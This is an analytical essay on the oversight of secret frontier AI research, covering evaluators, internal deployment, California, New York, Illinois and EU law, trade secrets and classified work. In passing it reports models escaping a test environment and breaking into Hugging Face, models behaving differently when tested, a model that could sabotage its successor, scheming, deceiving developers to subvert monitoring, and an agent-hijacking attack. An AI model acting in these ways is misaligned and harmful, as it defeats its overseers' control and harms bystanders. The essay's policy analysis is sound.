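# Overseeing secret frontier AI research: the limits of outside regulation, and the use of contracts, embedded evaluators and software

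## Who oversees frontier AI, and what they need to know

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models with capabilities at or near the highest yet reached. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that is no more than a year behind the best existing model on a broad set of tests. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and are known as frontier developers. Oversight of frontier AI means checking, from outside these companies, what the models can do, how they behave, and whether the developer controls them adequately.

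Almost all of that work depends on information that only the developer holds. Much of this information concerns models that the public cannot yet use, because a developer normally trains a model and uses it internally well before selling access.

### Regulators, auditors and evaluators

A regulator is a public body with the legal power to make a company disclose information or change its conduct. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, requires drug makers to hand over their trial results. An auditor checks a company's claims or practices against a stated standard, as an accountant checks a firm's books against accounting rules. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests models or assesses a developer's practices, usually without any legal power.

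Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation running it, and "verification" for confirming that one specific claim is true, such as how much computing power a training run used. Their proposed frontier AI audit includes both, but it also needs a standard to audit against, and the field mostly lacks standards. Evaluators told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that no common rules govern how they work with developers or what their reports have to include. So most of the outsiders who examine frontier models today are evaluators, even if press releases call them something else.

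Four of them come up constantly:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could do something dangerous. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*.
- Apollo Research specialises in scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend.
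- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government body that tests frontier models, often before their release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar testing from within the Department of Commerce, and is the US government's main point of contact for AI companies that want their models tested.

CAISI has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025 with the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Its official page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the new name is in line with that order. Work from before autumn 2026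 uses an older name.

The British and American bodies are part of government, but they deal with developers as evaluators. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary. A government body is also not necessarily independent of politics. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the American centre, nominally an independent division of its department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

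### One model, from training to release

Training sets the model's weights, the many numbers that determine how it responds. Later rounds often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards successful attempts. During training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and test some of them. By default, nobody outside the company sees any of this, and outsiders may not know that the training is happening.

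METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, gives reasons for paying attention to models before release. A thief who copies the weights has the model even if the developer later decides not to sell it. Stopping the training run doesn't remove this risk, because the weights still exist. A model may also misbehave during training, and a test just before release comes too late to prevent that. UK AISI has described a better arrangement, which is to test models at intervals throughout their lives, including whenever a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks.

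The next stage is internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. The system is now doing real work, and it may differ considerably from the version customers eventually get. Developers often use "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request. Staff can also let the system read the company's private code, write to experimental code or launch new training runs, which no customer's chatbot would have permission to do. An employee with the right permissions can change the system's instructions and so direct it towards something harmful, either deliberately or through a badly written prompt. The system also keeps changing, because no customers need a stable version and engineers can retrain it and connect it to other systems whenever they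 like.

Outsiders see very little of how AI companies use their own systems internally. They can learn about a product on the market without its maker's help, because users complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. Internal deployment provides none of these sources, as Kwon and Casper point out, so outsiders know mostly what the company has decided to tell them. Two state laws of 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are limited exceptions. They provide for confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but without the underlying test data. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, adds that it is unclear whether developers assess their internal systems in the way they assess the ones they release. If they don't, they too may discover a fault only when something breaks.

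Shortly before release, the developer may invite outside evaluators to test the model. OpenAI has supported independent tests of pre-release checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. Outside tests of GPT-5 included long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. Brundage and colleagues credit UK AISI and CAISI with finding safety issues that developers dealt with before release.

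Outside testing is also rushed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release. SecureBio cut down its plans and then got only four days, NPR reported, citing the nonprofit's own disclosure. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

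Outside testing also tends to come at the end of development, which more days of testing would not fix. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By then the company may have been using the model internally for a long time. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be the kind of evaluator its article recommends, but METR made much the same case more than a year and a half earlier.

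After release, anyone can put questions to the model, and the developer often publishes a "system card", a report that includes some test results. Most third-party assessment happens at this stage, using public products and public documents. But customers get the version with safeguards, through an interface that the company controls. Brundage and colleagues also observe that readers of the public documents can rarely tell the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

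Outsiders therefore see most at the last stage and least at the first two, where METR sees several of the most serious risks. Some older industries give regulators earlier access. Kwon and Casper note that in the United States, nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial plans and results to the FDA before and during testing.

### What oversight requires

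An ordinary restaurant inspection shows what an overseer needs. There are four things:

1. Knowing that a system or activity exists. The city licenses restaurants, so the inspector has a list of kitchens.
2. Getting access to it. The inspector can enter the kitchen and open the refrigerator, ideally without an appointment.
3. Understanding what is there. The inspector has a thermometer, and food scientists settled long ago which temperatures are unsafe.
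4. Being able to act. The inspector can order repairs or close the place.

All four are necessary. An inspector who can enter a kitchen and check food temperatures, but has no power to close the kitchen, can only complain about unsafe food.

The first requirement is mostly unmet for unreleased models, because nobody outside the developers keeps a list of them. New York's RAISE Act provides for a register of developers, but not of the systems they use internally. A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request code, data and even weights, but Kwon and Casper note that the officials would already have to know which company to ask. They call the problem circular, because officials need information to begin oversight but can compel it only through oversight.

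Outside evaluators get access to frontier models mostly on the developer's terms. Black-box access lets them send a model inputs and read its outputs, while white-box access also lets them examine its weights and internal activity. Some access is much better than none. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for a user, and used it to learn how the system's parts fit together. Its team later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. By OpenAI's account, the team combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents into an attack that worked about half the time. But no law requires developers to admit third-party evaluators, though the EU's AI Act recommends it, and the companies "have all the bargaining power", as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR.

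The restaurant comparison is weakest on understanding. A restaurant inspector can use a thermometer, but there is no agreed equivalent for an AI model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that test results are hard to extend beyond the settings of the test. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. These problems affect the developer's own staff as well as outside evaluators, so giving outsiders more access will not by itself fix them. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a similar point.

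An evaluator can warn the developer and, where its agreement allows, publish its findings, but it cannot order a company to halt a training run or to stop its engineers from using a model. Public authorities can sometimes do more, though often only late. For example, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after what its attorney general counted as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

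So the requirements that are met tend to be met by different groups. After the developer's own staff, evaluators see the most of an unreleased model, but they have no authority over it, and the officials who have some authority see much less. This split seems more serious than any single gap, since giving evaluators more access or officials more power would not fix it.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

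When METR published its argument in January 2025, much of it was a forecast. Two things changed by the summer of 2026.

The first was how much work developers had handed to their own models. Anthropic said in June that its model Claude had written over 80% of the company's internal code. OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code had risen a hundredfold in six months. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, which gives both figures, explains that a model that helps build its successor could also sabotage it, by altering a few numbers or steering researchers towards dead ends. The figures come from the companies themselves and measure how much work the models do. They don't show that a model could carry out such sabotage unnoticed.

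The second was harm to a bystander. In July 2026 OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared it to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't on board. After that it was much harder to treat internal use of AI models as a private matter between a company and its staff.

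The US government has so far relied largely on voluntary measures. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Three federal agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, including notifying the government. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to host outside evaluators in their offices, and OpenAI named its first four organisations in November.

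### Three proposed responses

Contractual binding makes a developer's duties enforceable through an agreement it has signed rather than a statute. It is meant mainly to address overseers' lack of power to act, since the other party to the contract could hold the developer to its promise without waiting for a legislature.

Embedding means placing an evaluator's staff inside the developer for a sustained period, with access close to an employee's. Embedded staff could learn about models and activities that a visitor would not be told about, whether by oversight or by choice, and they would have time to understand what they saw.

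Delegated software oversight lets an agreed program, instead of an outside person, inspect confidential systems or records and release only an agreed result. The developer and the evaluator both have something to protect, which Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call the problem of mutual privacy. The developer wants to keep its weights and methods secret. The evaluator has to hide its test questions, because a developer that saw them could train a model to pass. For training runs, Apollo Research has proposed that an independent human reviewer study the sensitive material and report only the conclusion. With software, the developer would not have to show the material even to a reviewer.

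## Commercial secrecy and what the law can compel

Developers withhold information about their models mainly to protect trade secrets and to avoid helping criminals or a hostile government misuse or steal the models. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

Commercial reasons for secrecy are easier for a regulator to accommodate than security reasons. A safety official doesn't compete with OpenAI, so OpenAI loses nothing commercially by showing her a training method, provided she keeps it to herself. But sharing the method creates a security risk however honest the officials are, because every additional computer that holds the information is another place to steal it from. A company can also sue a rival that uses a stolen trade secret and win damages, but no court can take back a published method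 for getting a model to help build a weapon.

### Sorting the secrets

Many items fall under both headings. This is a rough classification of four that come up often:

| Information | Trade secret? | Useful to an attacker? | Evidence of risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Yes, often among a developer's most valuable | Yes, to a state trying to build its own model | Yes, since a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat |
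| Total computing power used in training | Weakly, since rivals can often estimate it | Hardly | Yes, and some legal duties depend on it |
| A way around a model's safeguards | Hardly | Yes, until the developer fixes it | Yes |
| An unreleased model's test scores | Yes, until release | Somewhat, since they show which weights are worth stealing | Yes, often the best available |

The information that a developer most wants to hide is often the same information that would show whether its model is dangerous, although many company secrets, such as customer contracts, have nothing to do with safety. Suppose an unreleased model does very well on a hacking test. Competitors would like to know the score because it shows how far ahead the developer is, and thieves would like to know it too. Officials need to know it because it is a warning. The transcripts behind the score are even more sensitive,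 since they may contain working attacks. It therefore makes sense to tell the public less than officials, and a developer's reason for not publishing something may not justify keeping it from a regulator.

California's SB 53 (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025) lets a developer redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the full text for five years. The act lists these grounds separately but applies the same test to each, so a developer with a commercial motive can cite security whenever an item is both a trade secret and a security matter.

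### Internal deployment as the main blind spot

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, which Apollo Research published in April 2025, has the fullest early argument that internal deployment is where secrecy matters most. It goes roughly like this:

1. The most advanced systems will run inside the companies that build them before anyone else can use them.
2. One of the most valuable uses will be to automate AI research, because AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour these companies have.
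3. Better models then speed up the research that produces the next models, so a company that is ahead may get further ahead.
4. Such a company has less reason to sell its best systems. It might keep some of them in-house for their entire working lives.
5. Rules that apply only when a product reaches the market would miss those systems.

The primer describes two main risks. A scheming model could help build its successors without anyone noticing what it was doing to them. Or a company could accumulate enough economic and political power to threaten democratic institutions before the public knew what the company had.

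The fourth step is the most speculative, and the argument holds without it. If every model goes through a period of internal use before release, rules that begin at release start too late, even if the developer eventually sells everything it makes. Kwon and Casper point out in a January 2026 paper that a company's choices about its in-house systems determine what it will sell later and how soon, so the public has an interest in those choices even when every released product is safe.

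*AI Behind Closed Doors* reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that most used "deploy" in a way that could cover internal use. But SB 53, which became law five months later, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and deals with internal use in separate, much thinner provisions.

Better definitions would still not solve the problem that Kwon and Casper call static compliance. Product regulation is designed for finished products that someone can check before they go on sale, but an internal system keeps changing. If it can also call on other AI systems and alter the code they depend on, it is hard to say where "the system" ends, let alone which version an assessment covered.

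*AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends that developers prepare a system card before deploying a system internally, and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. The card would cover the system's capabilities, test results and safety measures. The primer calls this targeted transparency and draws on the rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides. It also suggests that governments could offer developers benefits in return, such as access to energy or help with security. Kwon and Casper's criticisms of existing law imply that regulators should get the underlying test data as well as the developer's summary, and that the rules should specify which changes to a system require a new report. Both additions seem right, though the second would be difficult to write for a system that changes every day.

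### Does secrecy prevent inspection?

People sometimes argue that regulators cannot inspect frontier research because the information is secret. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To judge an unreleased model, a regulator needs information that only the developer has.
2. Much of this information is secret, for legitimate reasons.
3. The law cannot make a company hand over legitimate secrets.
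4. Even if it could, the information would not stay secret once the government had it.
5. So regulators cannot inspect unreleased models.

Regulators generally need the developer's information, though not all of it for every purpose. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each network's size, the number of queries it could make and the depth of its access to the model under audit. Extra queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a model treated two groups of people differently. Deeper access was decisive for catching a developer that passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Access to one hidden layer made the crucial difference in detecting lies by four large language models.

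The models in the first two tasks were small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, so the numbers may not apply to frontier systems. Still, the pattern suggests that regulators will struggle to avoid the secrecy problem altogether. They can do some checks with little access, but probably not the ones that matter when they have reason to distrust the developer.

The law can make a company hand over its secrets, and regulators in other fields routinely receive them. A statute can make the information a condition of a licence, as with the trial data that drug companies give the FDA. It can also impose a standing duty to report, or let officials demand documents or inspect the premises. A company can challenge a demand in court as too broad or irrelevant, but American law has no absolute privilege for trade secrets. Judges usually address concerns about confidentiality by restricting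 who may see the material.

The leading American case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides for sale. Federal law let the agency use that data when considering competitors' applications and disclose some of it to the public. Monsanto argued that this took its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

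The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether the government had taken them depended on what it had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so breaking that promise could be a taking for which Monsanto could claim compensation. After 1978 the law specified how the agency could use and disclose the data. The Court found no taking of data submitted under those terms, because Monsanto knew them and submitted the data in exchange for the right to sell a pesticide.

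The Monsanto decision is a strong precedent for compelling information about models that a company wants to sell. It is somewhat weaker for models that stay inside the company, because the Court relied on the fact that Monsanto submitted its data in exchange for a registration, and a developer that never asks to sell a model gets no registration in return. But Monsanto was complaining that its data would be disclosed to the public and used for competitors' benefit. If an official reads a secret and does not share it, the secret keeps its commercial value, so a takings claim against confidential inspection would be much harder to win.

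Trade secrets have some legal protection once a company shares them with the government. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The company doesn't have to prove that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Exemption 4 only permits an agency to withhold the material, but the federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use reports from the state's public records law, and it requires the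 state to limit access to internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know.

Legal protection does not, however, stop hackers from breaking into the systems where agencies keep the sensitive information they need to do their jobs. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed a cyberattack. The intruders had reached documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine, and some of the stolen material appeared online the following month. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept security assessments of chemical plants. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but it warned the plants that they might have.

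Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can use even ordinary black-box access to work out characteristics of a model, extract training data or train a cheaper imitation. Developers therefore have reason to worry about who gets to query an unreleased system.

The harm from a leak depends on what is leaked. A leaked quarterly risk summary would embarrass the developer, but thieves who copied the weights from a government server would have the model permanently. A regulator can reduce the risk by reading sensitive material on the developer's premises and taking away only its own conclusions, and it will rarely need a copy of the weights. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason to limit what officials copy and store, but a much weaker reason for denying them access altogether.

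### California: summaries, incidents and whistleblowers

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million together with their affiliates. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them.

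A model that stays inside the company triggers no such report. Instead, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page has the portal for these summaries and for incident reports. The developer sends a summary every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. The act doesn't give the office the power to inspect the model, demand the test data or read what the developer has redacted from its public documents. It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general could enforce that prohibition over a dishonest summary, but someone would first have to discover that it was dishonest.

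Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition has four parts:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
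- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic" here means contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most dangerous model but nobody had yet been hurt, the theft alone would not be reportable.

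The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did not trigger mandatory reporting either, which Goyal and colleagues attribute to the narrow definition of a reportable incident. Only the clause on deception seems to leave room to argue otherwise. It excludes tests designed to elicit deception, and a test of hacking ability is arguably not one of those. But the models would also have had to deceive OpenAI itself and show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI makes the initial judgement about whether they did. A reporting law ought to cover cases like this, in which an unreleased model breaks into another company's systems.

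Information can also come from employees. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. It also bars contracts that would prevent such a report, which limits the use of nondisclosure agreements. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

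The act's whistleblower protections could bring out information that no summary would contain, because employees have already seen it. But they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming has only California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, and a lot of dangerous conduct in AI research is probably legal. The protected recipients are the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so an employee who goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator gets no protection from this part of the act.

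Only the attorney general can sue for penalties for breaches of the act's reporting duties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and far less for the largest developers. There is no official count yet of what companies have reported. The first summary of incidents, which will be anonymised and aggregated, is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

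Two further California laws of September 2026 concern the people who check AI developers. SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly states that no developer has to hire one. The designated organisations will report to the state each year on their own methods and funding, but the act does not require them to report what they found inside a developer. A developer may still want an audit, because if it is sued over harm its model caused, having been audited to a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

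AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not offer or conduct the audits it covers. The official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes independence requirements for auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct. The auditor's report goes to the audited company, so while both laws may improve audits, neither gives California officials new information about an unreleased model.

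### New York and Illinois: more duties from 2027

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. The act gives rulemaking authority to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that the amendment brought the act closer to California's, and that the act now identifies large developers by revenue instead of computing power.

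The New York act goes further than SB 53 in a few ways. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement identifies the company and, if it is privately or closely held, its owners. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 72 hours instead of 15 days. Large developers must also send summaries of internal-use risk assessments every three months unless the department agrees to a different schedule, Davis Polk notes. In California, the developer can choose a different reasonable schedule and notify the state.

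New York officials should therefore hear about incidents sooner, but they still won't receive a list of internal systems or the underlying test data. According to IRMI, the act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a system that a company uses only in its San Francisco offices could fall outside it. Kwon and Casper, who read the act before the amendment, also complained that its provisions on extensive internal use did not define "extensively". The new office might be able to define the term by rule, so its rulemaking authority could matter more than the shorter deadlines.

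Illinois has gone furthest of the three states, with the first American state law to require someone outside the company to check the developer's own account. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify as its main novelty in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists requirements on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results.

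Illinois will also receive regular summaries of risk assessments about internal use. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), these go to the state's emergency management agency, and both the agency and the attorney general must be told of critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The act protects whistleblowers and creates confidential channels for them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

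According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, but the duties to have a safety framework and an annual audit begin only in January 2028. Because the developer writes its own safety framework, an auditor could confirm that the company had followed it perfectly without establishing that the framework was any good. Officials may also learn little from an annual audit about an internal system that engineers rebuilt the following week. Even so, mandatory access for an outsider is a bigger change than another summary, and much will depend on who the auditors are and who pays them.

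### The European Union: power to examine the model

The EU's AI Act gives officials much stronger powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from the developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

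The Commission can also act on what it finds. Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 lets it fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds that include refusing access for an evaluation. The act deals with the trade-secret objection much as American law does. Officials may demand the information, but Article 78 requires them to keep it confidential.

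The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model carries this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

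The act is again weakest before release, since it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper argue that the act's language about putting a system into service for the provider's "own use" could cover internal deployment, and that the separate exemption for systems built solely for scientific research is narrow. These boundaries remain untested. A model that a company uses only in its American offices, to help with its own research, may well fall outside the act.

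Recital 97 of the act says that the duties on models should not apply to some purely internal uses, but also that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A developer and the Commission could therefore each find support in it. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding.

Internal models also require less documentation. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show how they comply, requires a detailed report on a model when it goes on the market. Kwon and Casper observe that the main document for internal systems is the company's general safety framework. Developers must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but they decide what counts as material. The Commission can therefore inspect a model it knows about, but it still depends on developers to tell it when there is something to inspect.

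### Congress has not yet acted

No federal statute in the United States gives a regulator comparable powers over frontier models. The main proposal is H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. According to Obernolte's office, the bill would create a national framework for developing and deploying the most advanced models, with duties that vary with the size of the developer (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

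The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September, and in late November Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals. The earlier Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let officials request code and weights, but Kwon and Casper read its enforcement provisions as applying only once a developer releases a system externally. On that reading, a company could refuse to cooperate over a purely internal system without penalty.

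A federal law could also weaken oversight by replacing the state laws with milder rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The second exception matters for developers that work for the military or the intelligence agencies.

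## Classified AI work

A company can choose whom to tell about its trade secrets, but not about classified information, which a government restricts by law to cleared people who need to know it. Some frontier developers supply models to military and intelligence agencies, so part of their work already falls under these rules, and a government could extend the rules to much more of it.

### How classification works

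In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 sets three levels of classification. Information is confidential if disclosing it could damage national security, secret if the damage could be serious, and top secret if it could be "exceptionally grave".

A clearance is an official finding, after a background investigation, that a person may see information up to a particular classification level. To see specific information, they also need a work-related reason, which officials call a need to know. Agencies can divide information further into compartments, each with its own list of approved people, and may refuse to acknowledge that some programmes exist, so an engineer with a top-secret clearance may know nothing about a secret project in the next building.

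Classified information differs from a trade secret mainly in who can give permission to share it. Stealing a trade secret is a crime, but OpenAI can show METR a training method under a nondisclosure agreement because the method belongs to OpenAI. If the method were classified, only the government could approve the disclosure, and an employee who showed it to an uncleared evaluator could go to prison. A safety regulator with a legal right to the company's documents couldn't see the method either if nobody on its staff had the right clearance.

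Under the order, officials may not classify information to hide a crime, inefficiency or an embarrassing mistake. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, so a private company's research doesn't become classified under the order just because it is dangerous.

### Three situations

The simplest case is a company doing classified work for a government. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies, and said the models refuse less often when handling classified material. Earlier that year OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at three nuclear weapons laboratories. Outside evaluators know these arrangements exist and can often test a related commercial model, but they can't test the customised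 version or learn what the agency does with it. The agency can see more and may have some control through its contract.

A government could also run its own project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people across all domains. Nobody has publicly identified a secret government effort to train a frontier model, although the public might not know about one. Oversight first requires knowing that a project exists, and overseers might not know about a secret one either. Laws like SB 53 would also be of little use, since they apply to companies, and states generally cannot regulate federal agencies.

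The third possibility is that a government imposes secrecy on research it neither paid for nor carried out. Two American laws allow this.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. Orders last up to a year, but the office can keep renewing them, and several thousand are in force. Inventors who obey can claim compensation, but disobeying an order can lead to loss of the patent and up to two years in prison. The act is badly suited to controlling AI research because the process starts with a patent application, which a developer never files if it protects a training method as a trade secret.

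The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes further within a narrower field. Its category of "restricted data" covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. No official has to classify the information first. The government reads the rule as covering even information that a private person works out from public sources, so people call such information "born secret".

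The government tested that reading in 1979, when it persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional. This uncertainty matters for AI because a model that combined public papers into a workable weapon design might produce restricted data in a company's office. Staff who needed outside advice might then be unable to show the transcript to an evaluator without a security clearance.

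The four requirements of oversight fail differently in each situation:

| Situation | Knowing it exists | Getting access | Understanding it | Being able to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company working under a classified contract | Often partly met, but uses stay secret | Fails for anyone the agency has not approved | Limited to cleared specialists and the developer | The agency can act; most regulators can't |
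| Government's own project | May fail completely | Fails for everyone outside the programme | Limited mostly to the people running it | Only other parts of the same government can act |
| Secrecy imposed on private research | The company is known, but the discovery may not be | Fails, since the developer may not share it | The developer may understand it and be unable to explain it | The agency imposing secrecy can act; a safety regulator may never hear of the problem |

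### Exemptions, lawsuits and a shortage of people

AI laws often leave out national security. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems that anyone sells, puts into service or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers private companies as well as armies, but under a recital to the act, a system also used for civilian purposes must follow the rules. The article also refers to AI systems, whereas the Commission's powers over frontier developers concern general-purpose models. A developer that sells one model to both the public and an army would therefore seem to keep its duties for that model, but a version built only for an intelligence agency could well be exempt.

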